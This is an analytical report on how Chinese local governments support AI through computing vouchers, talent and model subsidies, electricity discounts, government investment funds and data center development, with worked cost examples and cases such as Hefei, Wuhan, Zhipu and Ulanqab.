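Suppose a three-year-old startup in Shenzhen rents chips for 4 million yuan and receives the full 50 percent subsidy. The startup pays the data center 2 million, and the city pays the other 2 million after the work is finished. If the startup were less than a year old, it would pay 1.6 million and the city 2.4 million. If the bill were 30 million yuan, the cap would limit the city's share to 10 million, a third of the bill.

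The startup would receive up to 1.2 million yuan for the original 4 million yuan bill in Shanghai or E-Town, and up to 800,000 in Jiangxi. Beijing's city government would pay 300,000 if the startup qualified through a newly registered model.

The data center receives 4 million yuan in every case, but how much the voucher helps it depends on what the startup would have done otherwise. Suppose the job costs the center 800,000 yuan in electricity and staff time. If the startup could not have afforded the contract and the chips would have sat unused, the voucher leaves the center 3.2 million yuan better off. If the startup would have rented the same chips at full price, the center gains nothing from the voucher, which only saves the startup 2 million yuan.

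### Vouchers for half-empty data centers

A voucher can support a local data center as well as a startup, which matters to cities with idle computing capacity. The city may even own the data center through a local government financing vehicle. Shenzhen bars ownership ties between the supplier and the company that rents from it, but not between the supplier and the city. Public money that helps pay a startup's bill can therefore return as revenue to a city-owned company.

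In the earlier example, the failing center sold a third of its capacity for 500 million yuan a year. Suppose the city introduces a 30 percent voucher without a cap, and the center's sales rise by half to 750 million yuan. Existing customers claim the voucher along with new ones, so the city pays 225 million and customers pay the remaining 525 million. The center's sales have grown by 250 million yuan, but the city and the center together have gained only 25 million, before paying for the extra electricity.

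The center could have given customers the same deal by cutting prices by 30 percent, but it would then have reported sales of 525 million yuan instead of 750 million. With a voucher, the center looks healthier and can repay more of its loans. The city records the cost as support for innovation, which officials may find easier to defend than a bailout.

The extra computing can still be worthwhile. Once a city has bought the chips, letting a startup use them costs little more than the electricity, and the startup may create something useful. But local officials have reasons to increase computing use for its own sake. In *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), Chongqing's municipal government set a target of more than 10,000 companies "using computing power" by 2027. A district can help meet that target by paying companies to rent a few servers they barely need.

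Vouchers do not always help local data centers. Shenzhen's rules require suppliers to operate in the city but not to keep their chips there. A supplier could open a Shenzhen branch and rent out servers located in another province.

### Rewards for models, projects and people

Local governments also pay companies to produce things that officials can count. Xinhua's *Beijing leads Chinese cities in number of registered AI models* (2026) reports that Beijing's mayor, Yin Yong, told the city's legislature in January 2026 that Beijing consistently had the most registered and launched large models of any Chinese city. The 10 percent voucher for newly registered models helps keep that number high, but it could also encourage companies to register models that differ little from existing ones.

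E-Town offers separate awards of 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million yuan for models built for particular industries. The zone's *2026年人工智能行业大模型应用落地支持办事指南* (2026) requires proof that the company developed the model itself and has customers for it, and experts then score the applications. Requiring customers is a better test than registration because the company has to persuade someone to buy the model.

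Other subsidies go to customers. E-Town spends 100 million yuan a year on model vouchers, which cover half the cost of using an AI model, up to 5 million yuan. According to the zone's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026), the vouchers cover only models registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Registration thus gives a developer access to subsidized customers. Shanghai now also calls its model vouchers "token vouchers," after the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and bill usage.

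Shanghai pays up to 20 percent of the investment in demonstration projects, which are meant to show other companies how to use AI, with a limit of 10 million yuan. It pays up to 20 million yuan for the first application of a new AI software product. Smaller cities offer similar subsidies in smaller amounts. Quanzhou, in Fujian province, gives 50,000 yuan for each selected consumer product that uses AI, such as a smart wearable device. It gives 500,000 yuan to a newly recognized provincial AI laboratory and 1.5 million yuan to a national one.

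Cities also compete for people. Shanghai offers up to 300,000 yuan to individuals at leading AI companies, and up to 500 million yuan over three to five years to prominent researchers who set up new institutions. Zhuhai, near Macau, offers recent graduates a free apartment for a year and reduced rent for the next two, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. These incentives can help a city attract the people it needs, though possibly by drawing them away from other cities.

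### Cheap electricity for Chinese chips

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers using Chinese chips. These interior provinces have few AI startups but plenty of power, so it makes sense for them to subsidize data centers instead of the companies that rent from them.

The discount also helps Beijing's campaign for self-reliance. Chinese chips are less efficient than Nvidia's, so a data center that switches to them needs more electricity for the same work. If they needed 40 percent more, a center that used to pay 100 million yuan a year for electricity would pay 140 million at the normal price, but only 70 million with the full discount. It would still have to buy the chips and adapt its software, which may cost more than it saves on electricity.

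Vouchers help fill existing data centers, while subsidized electricity makes it more attractive to build new ones. If a country offers both, capacity may grow as fast as the demand meant to absorb it.

### What the subsidies achieve

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) presents a theoretical model partly motivated by city vouchers. In it, one provider owns a general AI model and the computers to run it. Two competing companies each pay the provider to fine-tune the AI model (train it further) on their own data, and then sell the results to consumers.

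If company *i* uses V<sub>i</sub> units of data, its product has quality q<sub>i</sub> = α + V<sub>i</sub>, where α is the quality of the original model. The computing costs the provider c<sub>F</sub>V<sub>i</sub>², and preparing the data costs the company c<sub>V</sub>V<sub>i</sub>². Because of the squares, each additional unit of data costs more than the last. Demand for the company's product is:

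d<sub>i</sub> = 1 − p<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>p</sub>(p<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>j</sub>) + q<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>q</sub>(q<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>j</sub>)

Here *p* is the product's price and *j* is the rival. The two θ terms measure how readily customers switch to a cheaper or better product. The provider first sets its prices for fine-tuning and for running the finished model. The companies then choose how much data to use and finally set their own prices.

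Qian and colleagues find that computing subsidies benefit consumers only when computing and data preparation costs are low, in which case the provider and both companies can also earn more. When costs are high, policies that make companies compete harder on price work better. Policies that increase competition on quality help consumers whatever the costs.

The cities introduced vouchers because computing power was expensive, but according to the model, that is when a subsidy helps consumers least. The result also suggests that vouchers could become more useful as computing gets cheaper, although companies would then need them less.

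The model assumes a single provider, but Chinese cities approve many suppliers, so companies have more choice. Its measure of consumer benefit also ignores what taxpayers spend. And it leaves out that cities may care more about creating local companies than about consumers, most of whom live elsewhere.

The vouchers are too new for much evidence on how they affect companies over time, but research on older Chinese subsidies is discouraging. In *Picking Winners?* (2022), Lee Branstetter, Guangwei Li and Mengjia Ren studied companies listed on China's stock markets from 2007 to 2018. Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, and companies that received them had slower productivity growth afterward. Even subsidies for research and innovation weren't linked to faster productivity growth, though subsidies were linked to higher employment. The productivity results could partly reflect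 governments helping companies already in trouble. They also may not apply to AI startups, most of which are younger and smaller than listed companies and may have more trouble raising money.

The evidence is more encouraging for some kinds of support. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that, among Chinese facial recognition companies that won government contracts, those whose contracts gave access to more government data went on to produce more commercial software. A demonstration project that gives a company useful data or a demanding customer might therefore help it more than a discount on computing.

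Shenzhen's rules make it possible to test the effect of its vouchers. Companies just under a year old can get 60 percent of their computing bill covered, while those just over a year old can get only 50 percent. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so the city could compare how much computing they rent and how they perform later.

Vouchers are too small to do much for frontier AI. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs more than $100 million, or about 700 million yuan. Shenzhen's annual voucher limit would cover less than 2 percent of that.

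### Lower prices do not create chips

Vouchers may do little even for small companies if good chips are scarce. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced Nvidia chips, and vouchers don't change that. If a city has 1,000 suitable chips and all are in use, vouchers only help some companies outbid others. Suppliers can then raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy.

Alibaba's cloud business raised prices for AI computing and related products by up to 34 percent from April 18, 2026, citing global demand for AI and higher supply costs, according to the brokerage report *Token暴增推动估值重构* (2026). The full increase would raise a 1 million yuan bill to 1.34 million. A customer with a 30 percent voucher would then pay 938,000 yuan, almost as much as it paid before the increase without a voucher.

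This objection doesn't apply to chips that would otherwise stand idle, and China has both idle capacity and shortages. But idle chips cannot always replace the ones companies want. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, says in its *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) that differences between types of chips, slow network connections and a poor match between supply and demand are holding the industry back.

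Higher demand could eventually lead chipmakers to expand production. Electricity discounts may encourage this more than vouchers do, because they give data centers a reason to buy Chinese chips. How quickly the shortage eases would still depend on how many good chips Chinese chipmakers can make.

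## Local government funds as investors in AI companies

Local governments also buy shares in AI developers and chipmakers. They can sell these shares at a profit if the company succeeds, whereas they never get back the money they spend on subsidies such as paying half of a startup's computing bill. They make many of these investments through government guidance funds, which recent official documents call government investment funds.

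Cities took up these funds partly because Beijing had restricted their earlier ways of attracting companies. *Government investment funds* (Lin and Tang 2026) traces the boom to 2014, when the State Council ordered local governments to stop luring companies with irregular tax breaks, subsidies and cheap land. Cities still wanted the companies, and buying shares let them offer money in what looked like an ordinary market transaction. Governments set up more than 400 funds in 2016, nearly 80 percent of which belonged to prefectures, counties and districts. Weaker provinces tended to create the most funds relative to the size of their economies.

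### From the city budget to the company

A city that sponsors a fund first sets a fundraising target and contributes part of the money from its budget. It then looks for outside investors, who are usually meant to provide 70 to 80 percent (Luong, Arnold and Murphy 2021, *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*). Chinese officials call this outside money "social capital," a term that covers money from state-owned banks and companies as well as private investors.

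Most funds are limited partnerships. A general partner manages the fund and chooses investments, while the limited partners supply the money and share the gains or losses. The general partner can be a private firm or a government-owned company.

Many city funds are funds of funds, which invest in smaller "sub-funds" run by professional managers rather than choosing companies themselves. Each manager raises more money and buys stakes in companies. Years later, the manager tries to sell those stakes on the stock market or to another investor, and passes the proceeds to the city and the sub-fund's other investors. If no buyer appears, the company or its founders may have to buy back the shares.

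A city can also skip the sub-fund and invest directly. Lin and Tang say this has become more common because local governments want more control over where companies settle. A professional manager may be better at judging a company, but a city official can negotiate for a factory while arranging the investment.

Cities that use sub-funds get a similar benefit through a local reinvestment requirement (*fantou*). The sub-fund's manager must invest typically 0.5 to 2 times the city fund's contribution in the city. Some cities count only investments in companies registered there. Others also count investments in outside companies that open a subsidiary, pay taxes or create jobs in the city. An AI company from Beijing might therefore open a research office in a smaller city so that a fund manager's investment in the company counts toward the requirement.

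### How one yuan becomes four

Ping An Securities (2024), in *政府引导基金的抉与择*, estimates that guidance funds have about four yuan to invest for each yuan of government money. If a city puts 100 million yuan into a fund of funds and outside investors match it, the fund has 200 million. It invests that in sub-funds, whose managers raise another 200 million, so the sub-funds have 400 million yuan to invest.

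The result depends on how much of each sub-fund the city's fund supplies. Lin and Tang say the limit is usually 20 to 30 percent. At 25 percent, the same 200 million yuan would produce a total of 800 million. But some local governments contribute a larger share to attract good managers, and Ping An cites a Shenzhen district that allows up to 70 percent of a sub-fund to come from government and state-owned sources.

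The reinvestment requirement can tie up most of this money. In the first example, the city's fund supplied 200 million of the sub-funds' 400 million yuan. Requiring the sub-funds to invest 1 times that contribution locally commits half of their money, and requiring 2 times commits all of it. If the city has few promising AI companies, the managers have to back weak ones or persuade companies from elsewhere to open an office there.

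Much of the extra money comes from other parts of the state. Yang (2025) reports in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* that institutions wholly or partly owned by the state accounted for more than 80 percent of the capital committed to China's private equity and venture capital industry by mid-2024. If the 400 million yuan followed that pattern, at most 80 million would come from fully private investors. Each yuan from a state-linked investor would then have attracted about a quarter of a yuan from a private one.

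*Balancing Safety, Returns, and Local Economic Benefits* (Yue, 2025) attributes more than 80 percent to government investment funds alone. That share is probably too high, since Ping An attributes 40.6 percent of disclosed commitments to new yuan funds in 2023 to guidance funds and other government bodies. State-owned companies and banks likely account for much of the difference.

### Targets and actual money

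Officials often announce a fund's target size, which can be far more than it raises. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, Wei, Ang and Jia (2023) found that only 26 percent of funds had reached their targets by 2021, and that only about a third had made any investments. They blame a shortage of good private partners and startups, changes of local leadership and the difficulty of judging a fund's performance. A new Party secretary may see little reason to finish raising money for a predecessor's fund.

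| Date | Number of funds | Target or pledged capital | Capital raised or managed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,741 | 11 trillion yuan targeted | 4.76 trillion yuan raised | Luong and colleagues |
| End of 2021 | 1,849 | 10.18 trillion yuan targeted | No total given | Wei and colleagues |
| End of 2023 | No count given | 12.19 trillion yuan targeted | No total given | Yang |
| Mid-2024 | More than 2,000 | No total given | About 4.5 trillion yuan managed | Yang |
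| End of 2024 | More than 2,000 | More than 8 trillion yuan pledged | No total given | Lin and Tang |

These figures are based on different definitions, so they can't show exactly how fast the funds grew. Lin and Tang also reproduce another data provider's count of only 1,627 funds worth 3.35 trillion yuan at the end of 2024. Their own database contained just over 1,900 funds with business registrations at the end of 2025.

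Governments created 32 percent fewer funds in 2024 than in 2023, and pledged capital fell 37 percent, according to the Lowy Institute. It attributes the decline to tight local finances and to Beijing's efforts to align the funds with national priorities.

The central government opened its own national venture capital guidance fund on December 26, 2025, with 100 billion yuan of government capital. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance, which launched the fund, want it to reach up to 1 trillion yuan, according to Zhu (2025) in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. That would be ten times the government's contribution, a far higher ratio than Ping An estimates for existing funds. Three regional funds under it cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. Each is worth more than 50 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Venture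 capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green light* (2025).

Since December 2024, cities have also been able to finance their funds with special bonds, which local governments issue to pay for projects that earn revenue. The State Council left guidance funds off its list of banned uses for the bonds that month, and Lin and Tang report that many local governments have since borrowed this way. Shanghai used special bonds to expand its fund for future industries from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan, according to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality. The city has to pay interest on the bonds even if the fund's startups fail.

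### Funds for AI

China set up a national AI industry investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Much of its money comes from the third phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund. Several cities have their own AI funds. Shanghai set up a 22.5 billion yuan AI fund of funds in 2024, alongside funds for chips and biomedicine. Beijing has a 10 billion yuan AI fund, and Shenzhen announced one of the same size for AI and robotics in 2025.

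Shanghai's government wants the national, city and district funds to work together and focus on young, small companies. By the end of November 2025, the city's three funds of funds had approved 27.94 billion yuan for 31 sub-funds and 16 direct investments. The city's science commission says the sub-funds raised 5.4 times the city's contribution. The commission has an interest in reporting a high number, and it doesn't separate private money from money from other state bodies.

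Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models and is known abroad as Z.ai, has raised money from local state investors in five cities. Beijing's AI fund invested in 2024. In March 2025, Reuters reported three more deals: a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan that included Hangzhou, 500 million yuan from a state-owned conglomerate in Zhuhai, and 300 million yuan from Chengdu. Two state-owned investors in Shanghai added 1 billion yuan in July.

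The deals in these four cities came to about 2.8 billion yuan. Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, according to its listing prospectus, so local governments can be a significant source of funding for a leading AI developer.

Zhipu said the Hangzhou round would help it serve businesses in the surrounding region. The other cities could hope for local offices, customers and AI projects, and each could announce a partnership with a well-known company. But Zhipu kept its headquarters in Beijing. Its Hong Kong listing in January 2026 also gave investors a market price for their shares and a way to sell them eventually.

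Biren, a Shanghai company that designs AI chips, had a greater need for state investors. The United States put it on a trade blacklist in October 2023, which made it harder to have its chips made abroad. Shanghai's science commission lists Biren among the companies that the city's funds of funds backed directly. Reuters reported in June 2025 that state-backed investors from Shanghai and Guangdong had also joined a funding round of about 1.5 billion yuan. Biren listed in Hong Kong on January 2, 2026, while still losing money.

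Shanghai thus helped keep Biren, a chip designer and possible local alternative to Nvidia, and its engineers in the city. That is arguably a more solid gain than a branch office of a company based elsewhere, but it depends on whether Biren can get enough manufacturing capacity and sell its chips at a profit.

### Why Hefei succeeded and Wuhan failed

Many local officials want to copy Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. In September 2008, the city agreed to help BOE, a maker of display screens, build a 17.5 billion yuan factory. Ping An says Hefei promised 6 billion yuan and guaranteed another 3 billion that the partners hoped to raise elsewhere. Banks were to lend the remaining 8.5 billion. This was a large risk, because the city's total revenue in 2007 was 21.5 billion yuan and BOE had lost 1.77 billion in 2006.

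Hefei had good reason to want a screen maker, because several large appliance companies had already moved there and Chinese television makers relied on imported panels. Suppliers such as Corning followed the panel maker BOE to the city. Hefei put another 10 billion yuan into a second BOE factory and 18 billion into a third, and BOE became the world's largest supplier of LCD television panels.

Hefei made money on some of its shares, including a profit of 1.33 billion yuan from sales in December 2017 and January 2018. That profit was small compared with the 34 billion yuan it committed to the three factories, so much of the benefit came from the industry that grew up around them. The city later invested in chipmaking and the electric car company NIO.

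Hefei was also lucky. In 2021, it put 2.2 billion yuan into O-Film, a camera maker that had just lost Apple as a customer. O-Film lost 5.18 billion yuan the following year, then recovered after winning orders for a Huawei phone. By December 2024, its shares were worth about twice what Hefei had paid.

Wuhan's investment in Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) went very differently. The company started in 2017 with plans to invest 128 billion yuan and make some of China's most advanced chips. A company owned by Wuhan's Dongxihu district held 10 percent, and a little-known Beijing company held the other 90 percent but never paid for its share. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former senior executive at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and bought an advanced machine for printing circuits onto chips, which it soon used as collateral for a bank loan.

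In July 2020, the district warned that the project could stall for lack of money. The district took over HSMC that November, and the company dismissed its remaining staff in early 2021, having produced no chips for sale.

Both governments took big risks on difficult technology, but Hefei chose BOE, a listed company with experienced engineers and a working factory. Hefei also had local customers for the screens. HSMC had to build a company and a factory from nothing, with a majority owner that contributed no money. Requiring the majority owner to pay its share first would have stopped HSMC without affecting BOE, while a ban on investing in loss-making companies would have blocked BOE as well.

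The comparison may still make Hefei's success look easier to repeat than it is. Lin and Tang complain that researchers have focused on places like Hefei and paid too little attention to cities that followed the trend and did badly.

### Beijing's rules of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, the General Office of the State Council (2025) issued the first national guidance for these funds. It barred governments from setting up funds to attract investment, which in China usually means luring companies from elsewhere. It also encouraged them to reduce or abolish reinvestment requirements. It told counties to strictly control new funds, and counties with enough money and suitable industries would need a higher government's approval to set one up. Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over* (2025) describes the guidance as an attempt to fix persistent problems in how the funds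 set goals, invest and measure results.

The State Council's ban on government funds meant to lure companies is hard to enforce, because a city can say that its fund supports innovation while still using it for that purpose. A reinvestment requirement would be better evidence of the city's intentions, but the State Council did not ban such requirements.

The NDRC and three other departments followed with more detailed rules, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, on January 12, 2026. LexisNexis China's *NDRC to Strengthen Layout Planning for Government Investment Funds* (2025) had reported a public consultation the previous summer. Under the new rules, funds cannot invest in industries that national policy restricts or is phasing out. They also cannot guarantee company debts, trade derivatives or disguise loans as share purchases in ways that add to hidden local debt.

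AI is not on the banned list, but funds must assess investments in encouraged industries carefully to avoid following trends and duplicating capacity. Each province must send the NDRC a list of priority industries for its funds, which it can normally revise only once a year. Under the rules, an area with several similar funds should adjust them and encourage mergers.

Before setting up a fund, a government department must ask the development and reform commission at its own level of government whether the planned investments fit national policy. In a city, that commission works under the same mayor who may want the fund. Funds that need a higher government's approval should get a more independent review.

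The NDRC also introduced a system for evaluating where funds invest. The results will affect funds' budgets, whether they can continue and how superiors assess their managers, according to *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* (Zhu, 2026). In June 2026, the State Council tightened the rules again. *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段* (2026), by the credit rating agency Dagong, says counties should in principle not set up new funds of this type, though they can ask a higher government for an exception. Provinces are to merge overlapping funds in stages.

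There is some evidence that local governments are complying, but most of it is new rules. Shanghai's Huangpu district revised its *黄浦区政府投资基金管理办法* in July 2026, and the revised version bans duplicate guidance funds for the same field and stage of investment, though the ban may predate the revision. Another Shanghai district, Qingpu, cited the State Council's guidance when it issued its *上海青浦发展创业投资引导基金管理办法* in November 2025, but those rules govern the district's own venture capital guidance fund.

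Lin and Tang report that some reinvestment requirements have fallen from about twice the government's contribution to an equal amount or less. In the earlier example, that would free half of the sub-funds' money for companies elsewhere. The drop in new funds in 2024 is weaker evidence because it came before the State Council's guidance.

Local governments may also shift their investments elsewhere, as they did after Beijing restricted tax breaks in 2014. The new rules apply to funds that governments finance through their budgets, so they may not cover a city-owned company that buys shares with its own money. Zhuhai's investment in Zhipu came from such a company.

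### More strategic or more cautious

Supporters of central control argue that it will direct money toward national needs. In *New Vision for Govt Investment Fund Management* (Sun and Liu, 2026), Liu Guoyan, a researcher at an institute under the NDRC, said the rules would make public spending more efficient by giving funds clear targets and checking their results. The funds do have room to improve. Lin and Tang found that real estate was among the industries that received the most money from government-linked funds. They also found that the largest funds in almost every province listed many of the same high-tech industries, although only a few provinces had the companies and expertise to compete in them.

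Central control can also help a fund reach a useful size. The first phase of the Big Fund raised 138.7 billion yuan, more than its target of 120 billion, according to Wei and colleagues. But the fund ran into serious trouble despite Beijing's control. In 2022, anti-corruption authorities investigated several people who had run it, including its president, Ding Wenwu.

Critics worry that more supervision will make managers avoid young companies, the companies the funds are supposed to help. A private investor can accept nine failures if the tenth company makes enough money, but a state fund manager may have to explain each failure to auditors and Party inspectors. Lin and Tang say many managers therefore prefer established companies, or require startups to buy back the fund's shares if they miss performance targets. These startups carry much the same risk as if they had borrowed the money.

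Fear of blame can also stop managers from selling. Selling at a loss means admitting that state assets lost value, so managers may hold on in the hope of a recovery. This problem is becoming urgent because many funds date from 2016 to 2018 and reach the end of their terms between 2024 and 2028. Ping An cites figures for 2022 showing that only 13 percent of guidance funds had paid back at least what investors put in, compared with 45 percent of commercial funds of funds.

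The State Council has tried to address this by telling governments not to judge funds on a single investment or a single year's results, and by encouraging them to protect managers who lose money despite doing their jobs properly. Shanghai's state assets regulator has adopted such protections for funds run by city-owned companies. Managers probably won't trust these promises until some of them have lost money and kept their jobs.

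The new rules could even make funds' investments more alike. Fund managers have the same reason as mayors to follow a national priority such as AI, even where another industry might suit the city better. Provincial lists may counter this if provinces choose different industries and the NDRC challenges lists that are too similar. But if every province lists AI, managers will have another reason to invest in it.

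Too much caution among fund managers could also reduce private investment. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford research brief, reports that among AI companies with both government and private venture capital, 71 percent received the government money first. Private investors seem to treat it as a sign that a company is worth backing. Government funds also tended to choose companies that had produced less software, and those companies later grew faster than the ones private investors chose. It is unclear whether the extra innovation was worth the cost. But if managers back only established companies, young AI firms could lose both the government's money and the private investment that often follows it.

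## How local governments get data centers built

Data centers appeal to local officials because they stay in the city, whereas an AI company the city has invested in can leave. Some officials now steer investment funds toward computing infrastructure. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, set up a 2 billion yuan guidance fund with power and computing infrastructure as its priorities, and had placed 1.085 billion yuan of it by June 2026, according to Zhang and Xu.

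A fund of that size covers little of the cost of a large AI campus, which can run to tens of billions of yuan, mostly for chips. The host government mainly supplies land, permits and help with electricity, and tries to persuade someone else to pay for the rest.

### From a signing ceremony to working servers

On March 25, 2024, the data center company VNET announced an agreement with the government of Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people in Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing. The research group Epoch AI, which has followed the project through satellite images, reports in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) that workers began clearing land in March 2024, the first building opened around July 2025, and the fourth opened around December. The campus then had 221 megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment, and Epoch AI expects it to have 700 MW by late 2027.

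Local officials control land more than anything else a data center needs. The government takes over farmland, compensates villagers and sells the developer the right to use the site. Zhang Zhiyong, a farmer near Ulanqab, received more than 200,000 yuan for about 0.7 hectares, according to UA.News' *Ulanqab in China signs 109 computing center projects*. At that rate, compensation for the 73 hectares of VNET's planned cluster would come to about 21 million yuan. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has already cost $8.4 billion, so even free land would barely change the budget. The developer probably benefits more from getting a site quickly. But the city may pay for roads and site preparation before the developer has spent much, and it loses that money if the project stalls.

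Residents are unlikely to stop a project. Henry Wang, who heads a Chinese think tank, says in CBS News's *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* that data centers face no opposition in China. Some nearby farmers and stallholders welcome them, but the government also tolerates little protest.

A local planning committee approves a data center's design. In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, the committee for the Horinger New Area district approved a data center for ByteDance's cloud business in 2024. China Daily's *Volcano Engine Computing Power Center launches in Hohhot* (2024) lists four data center buildings with 100 MW of rack power and a substation to bring in electricity from the high-voltage grid.

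The developer also files the project with the development and reform commission, usually the local one, which records its size and planned investment. Filing doesn't oblige the developer to build, so lists of filed projects can grow much faster than computing capacity. Large projects now need national approval as well.

Officials then review how much electricity the center will use. In the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, energy quotas limit new capacity, according to the energy research company BloombergNEF, cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities*. In the north and northwest, new data centers must get more than 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. They can connect directly to wind and solar farms or buy green energy certificates. A center that buys certificates can count its power as green while the local grid still uses coal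 power. That may be why Alibaba Cloud reports 90 percent green power at its Ulanqab data center, in Caixin Global's *How a windswept city in north China became an AI powerhouse* (2026), while CBS News describes fossil fuels as the area's main source of power.

Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. Two central state companies run most of China's grid, so a mayor can lobby for a new power line but usually can't order one. Local governments have more say over where wind and solar farms go. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* describes the Ulanqab government's plan to develop wind and solar power for an entire industrial park and distribute it to the data centers there. The surrounding area has room for about 10 gigawatts of wind and solar. If the data centers arrive late, the city could have trouble selling the power.

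Some companies take on this risk themselves. Centrin Data built 300 MW of wind and solar capacity and a 16-kilometer line to its data center in Ulanqab, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*. The central government encourages such connections. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the 2026–2030 plan treats computing as an electricity load to plan for and connect directly to clean power, which the previous plan did not mention.

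Forecasts of how much power data centers will need differ widely. Data centers used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. For 2030, BNEF forecasts 329 billion, while the head of the National Energy Administration expects 800 billion, according to Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. A local government that builds for the higher forecast could end up with far too many power lines and wind farms.

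Someone also has to pay for chips and construction, which cost far more than electricity. Epoch AI's estimates for VNET's completed campus imply that building and equipping 1 GW of computing costs about 250 billion yuan. At Ulanqab's electricity price of around 0.35 yuan per kWh, running 1 GW all year would cost about 3 billion yuan. Local officials nevertheless advertise cheap power as a major advantage. One in Horinger told China Daily in 2026 that electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, which exclude chips and construction. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites an estimate that electricity accounts for about 5 percent of the total three-year cost of a 400 MW center.

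Cheap power is therefore a weaker reason to build data centers in remote places than officials suggest, but an adequate supply is essential. Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin Global that power supply has become the main bottleneck for data centers, as processors and then storage once were.

The buyer of the chips takes the largest financial risk because chips lose value quickly, though local governments can subsidize the purchase. Epoch AI thinks that VNET's campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and that ByteDance may own them. In that case, ByteDance would bear most of the loss if the chips became obsolete, and VNET would still have buildings to rent to someone else.

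Building a data center normally takes 6 to 12 months in China and 12 to 24 in the United States, according to Caixin Global, which also reports that one made from prefabricated modules can be built in Ulanqab in 100 days. VNET's first building took about 15 months from land clearing to operation, so 100 days is probably a best case.

### Who builds the center and who pays if it fails

Once a data center opens, its operator has to find customers if it doesn't already have them. How much the city could lose depends on who built the center.

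| | Local government financing vehicle | State telecom company | Technology company with signed demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to build | City or county leaders | The telecom company, often after lobbying by the city | The company, when it or a tenant needs capacity |
| Who raises the money | The vehicle, with the city behind it | The telecom company | The company, its tenant and their lenders |
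| Expected customers | Local businesses, many of them not yet found | Cloud customers, government bodies and large companies | The company itself or a tenant with a long contract |
| Who loses most if it stands empty | The city and the vehicle's lenders | A company owned by the central government | The company or its tenant |

Local governments take the most risk when a financing vehicle builds the data center. A city is most likely to use one where no large company wants to build, which suggests that future demand may be weak. Irene and Nick cite a Chinese magazine that found in February 2025 that regions including Ningxia, Xinjiang and Guizhou had rushed to build AI computing parks, some in the hope that customers would follow. The hypothetical 5 billion yuan center that sold a third of its capacity would belong to this group.

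State telecom companies build more than anyone else. In the first seven months of 2026, they won more than half of data center tenders worth at least 100 million yuan (Wu, 2026, *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition*). China Telecom began work in Horinger in 2011, five years before Inner Mongolia had a strategy for the industry (Sinocities, *Mapping China's inland data centers*). China Mobile later built a center nearby with a capacity of 6,700 P (China Daily, 2025). The center spent about 290 million yuan on electricity in 2025. A national telecom company can cover losses at one site with income from its other businesses, which a county can't do.

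Technology companies usually build because they need the capacity. Alibaba Cloud opened its first project in Ulanqab in 2020, ran out of room when demand jumped in late 2023 and now operates nearly half of the city's data centers. Companies that rent out data centers, such as GDS, can sign customers in advance. GDS's average AI order now exceeds 50 MW and its contracts last 8 to 15 years, according to BTW Media. Long contracts protect the owner if demand falls, but a customer with a 15-year contract will probably have to replace its chips several times.

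Many projects combine these types. VNET signed its Ulanqab agreement with Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, an investment company controlled by a state-owned highway group from another province. The private operator Chindata (2025) announced a center in Shaoguan, Guangdong, that also involves the city government and a materials manufacturer and includes plans to expand the regional grid. If such a project fails, its partners may dispute who should cover the loss, and the host city could lose the most if it has guaranteed their loans.

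### How much capacity China has and plans to build

By the end of June 2026, China's intelligent computing capacity had reached 2.185 million P, up 177 percent in a year, according to Wu. The NDRC had counted 1.882 million P three months earlier. China also had 15.56 million standard data center racks in operation, including racks of ordinary servers.

MIIT aims for 9.8 million P by 2030, according to the Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026). If MIIT counts capacity the same way, reaching that target from the June level would take growth of about 40 percent a year, which is still fast but much slower than the past year's growth.

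According to Wu, intelligent computing infrastructure projects accounted for 728.8 billion yuan of investment in the first three quarters of 2026. Only 13.6 percent of the projects had begun operating, and 71.6 percent were still being planned and prepared. Much of the 728.8 billion is probably money that companies and governments have yet to spend.

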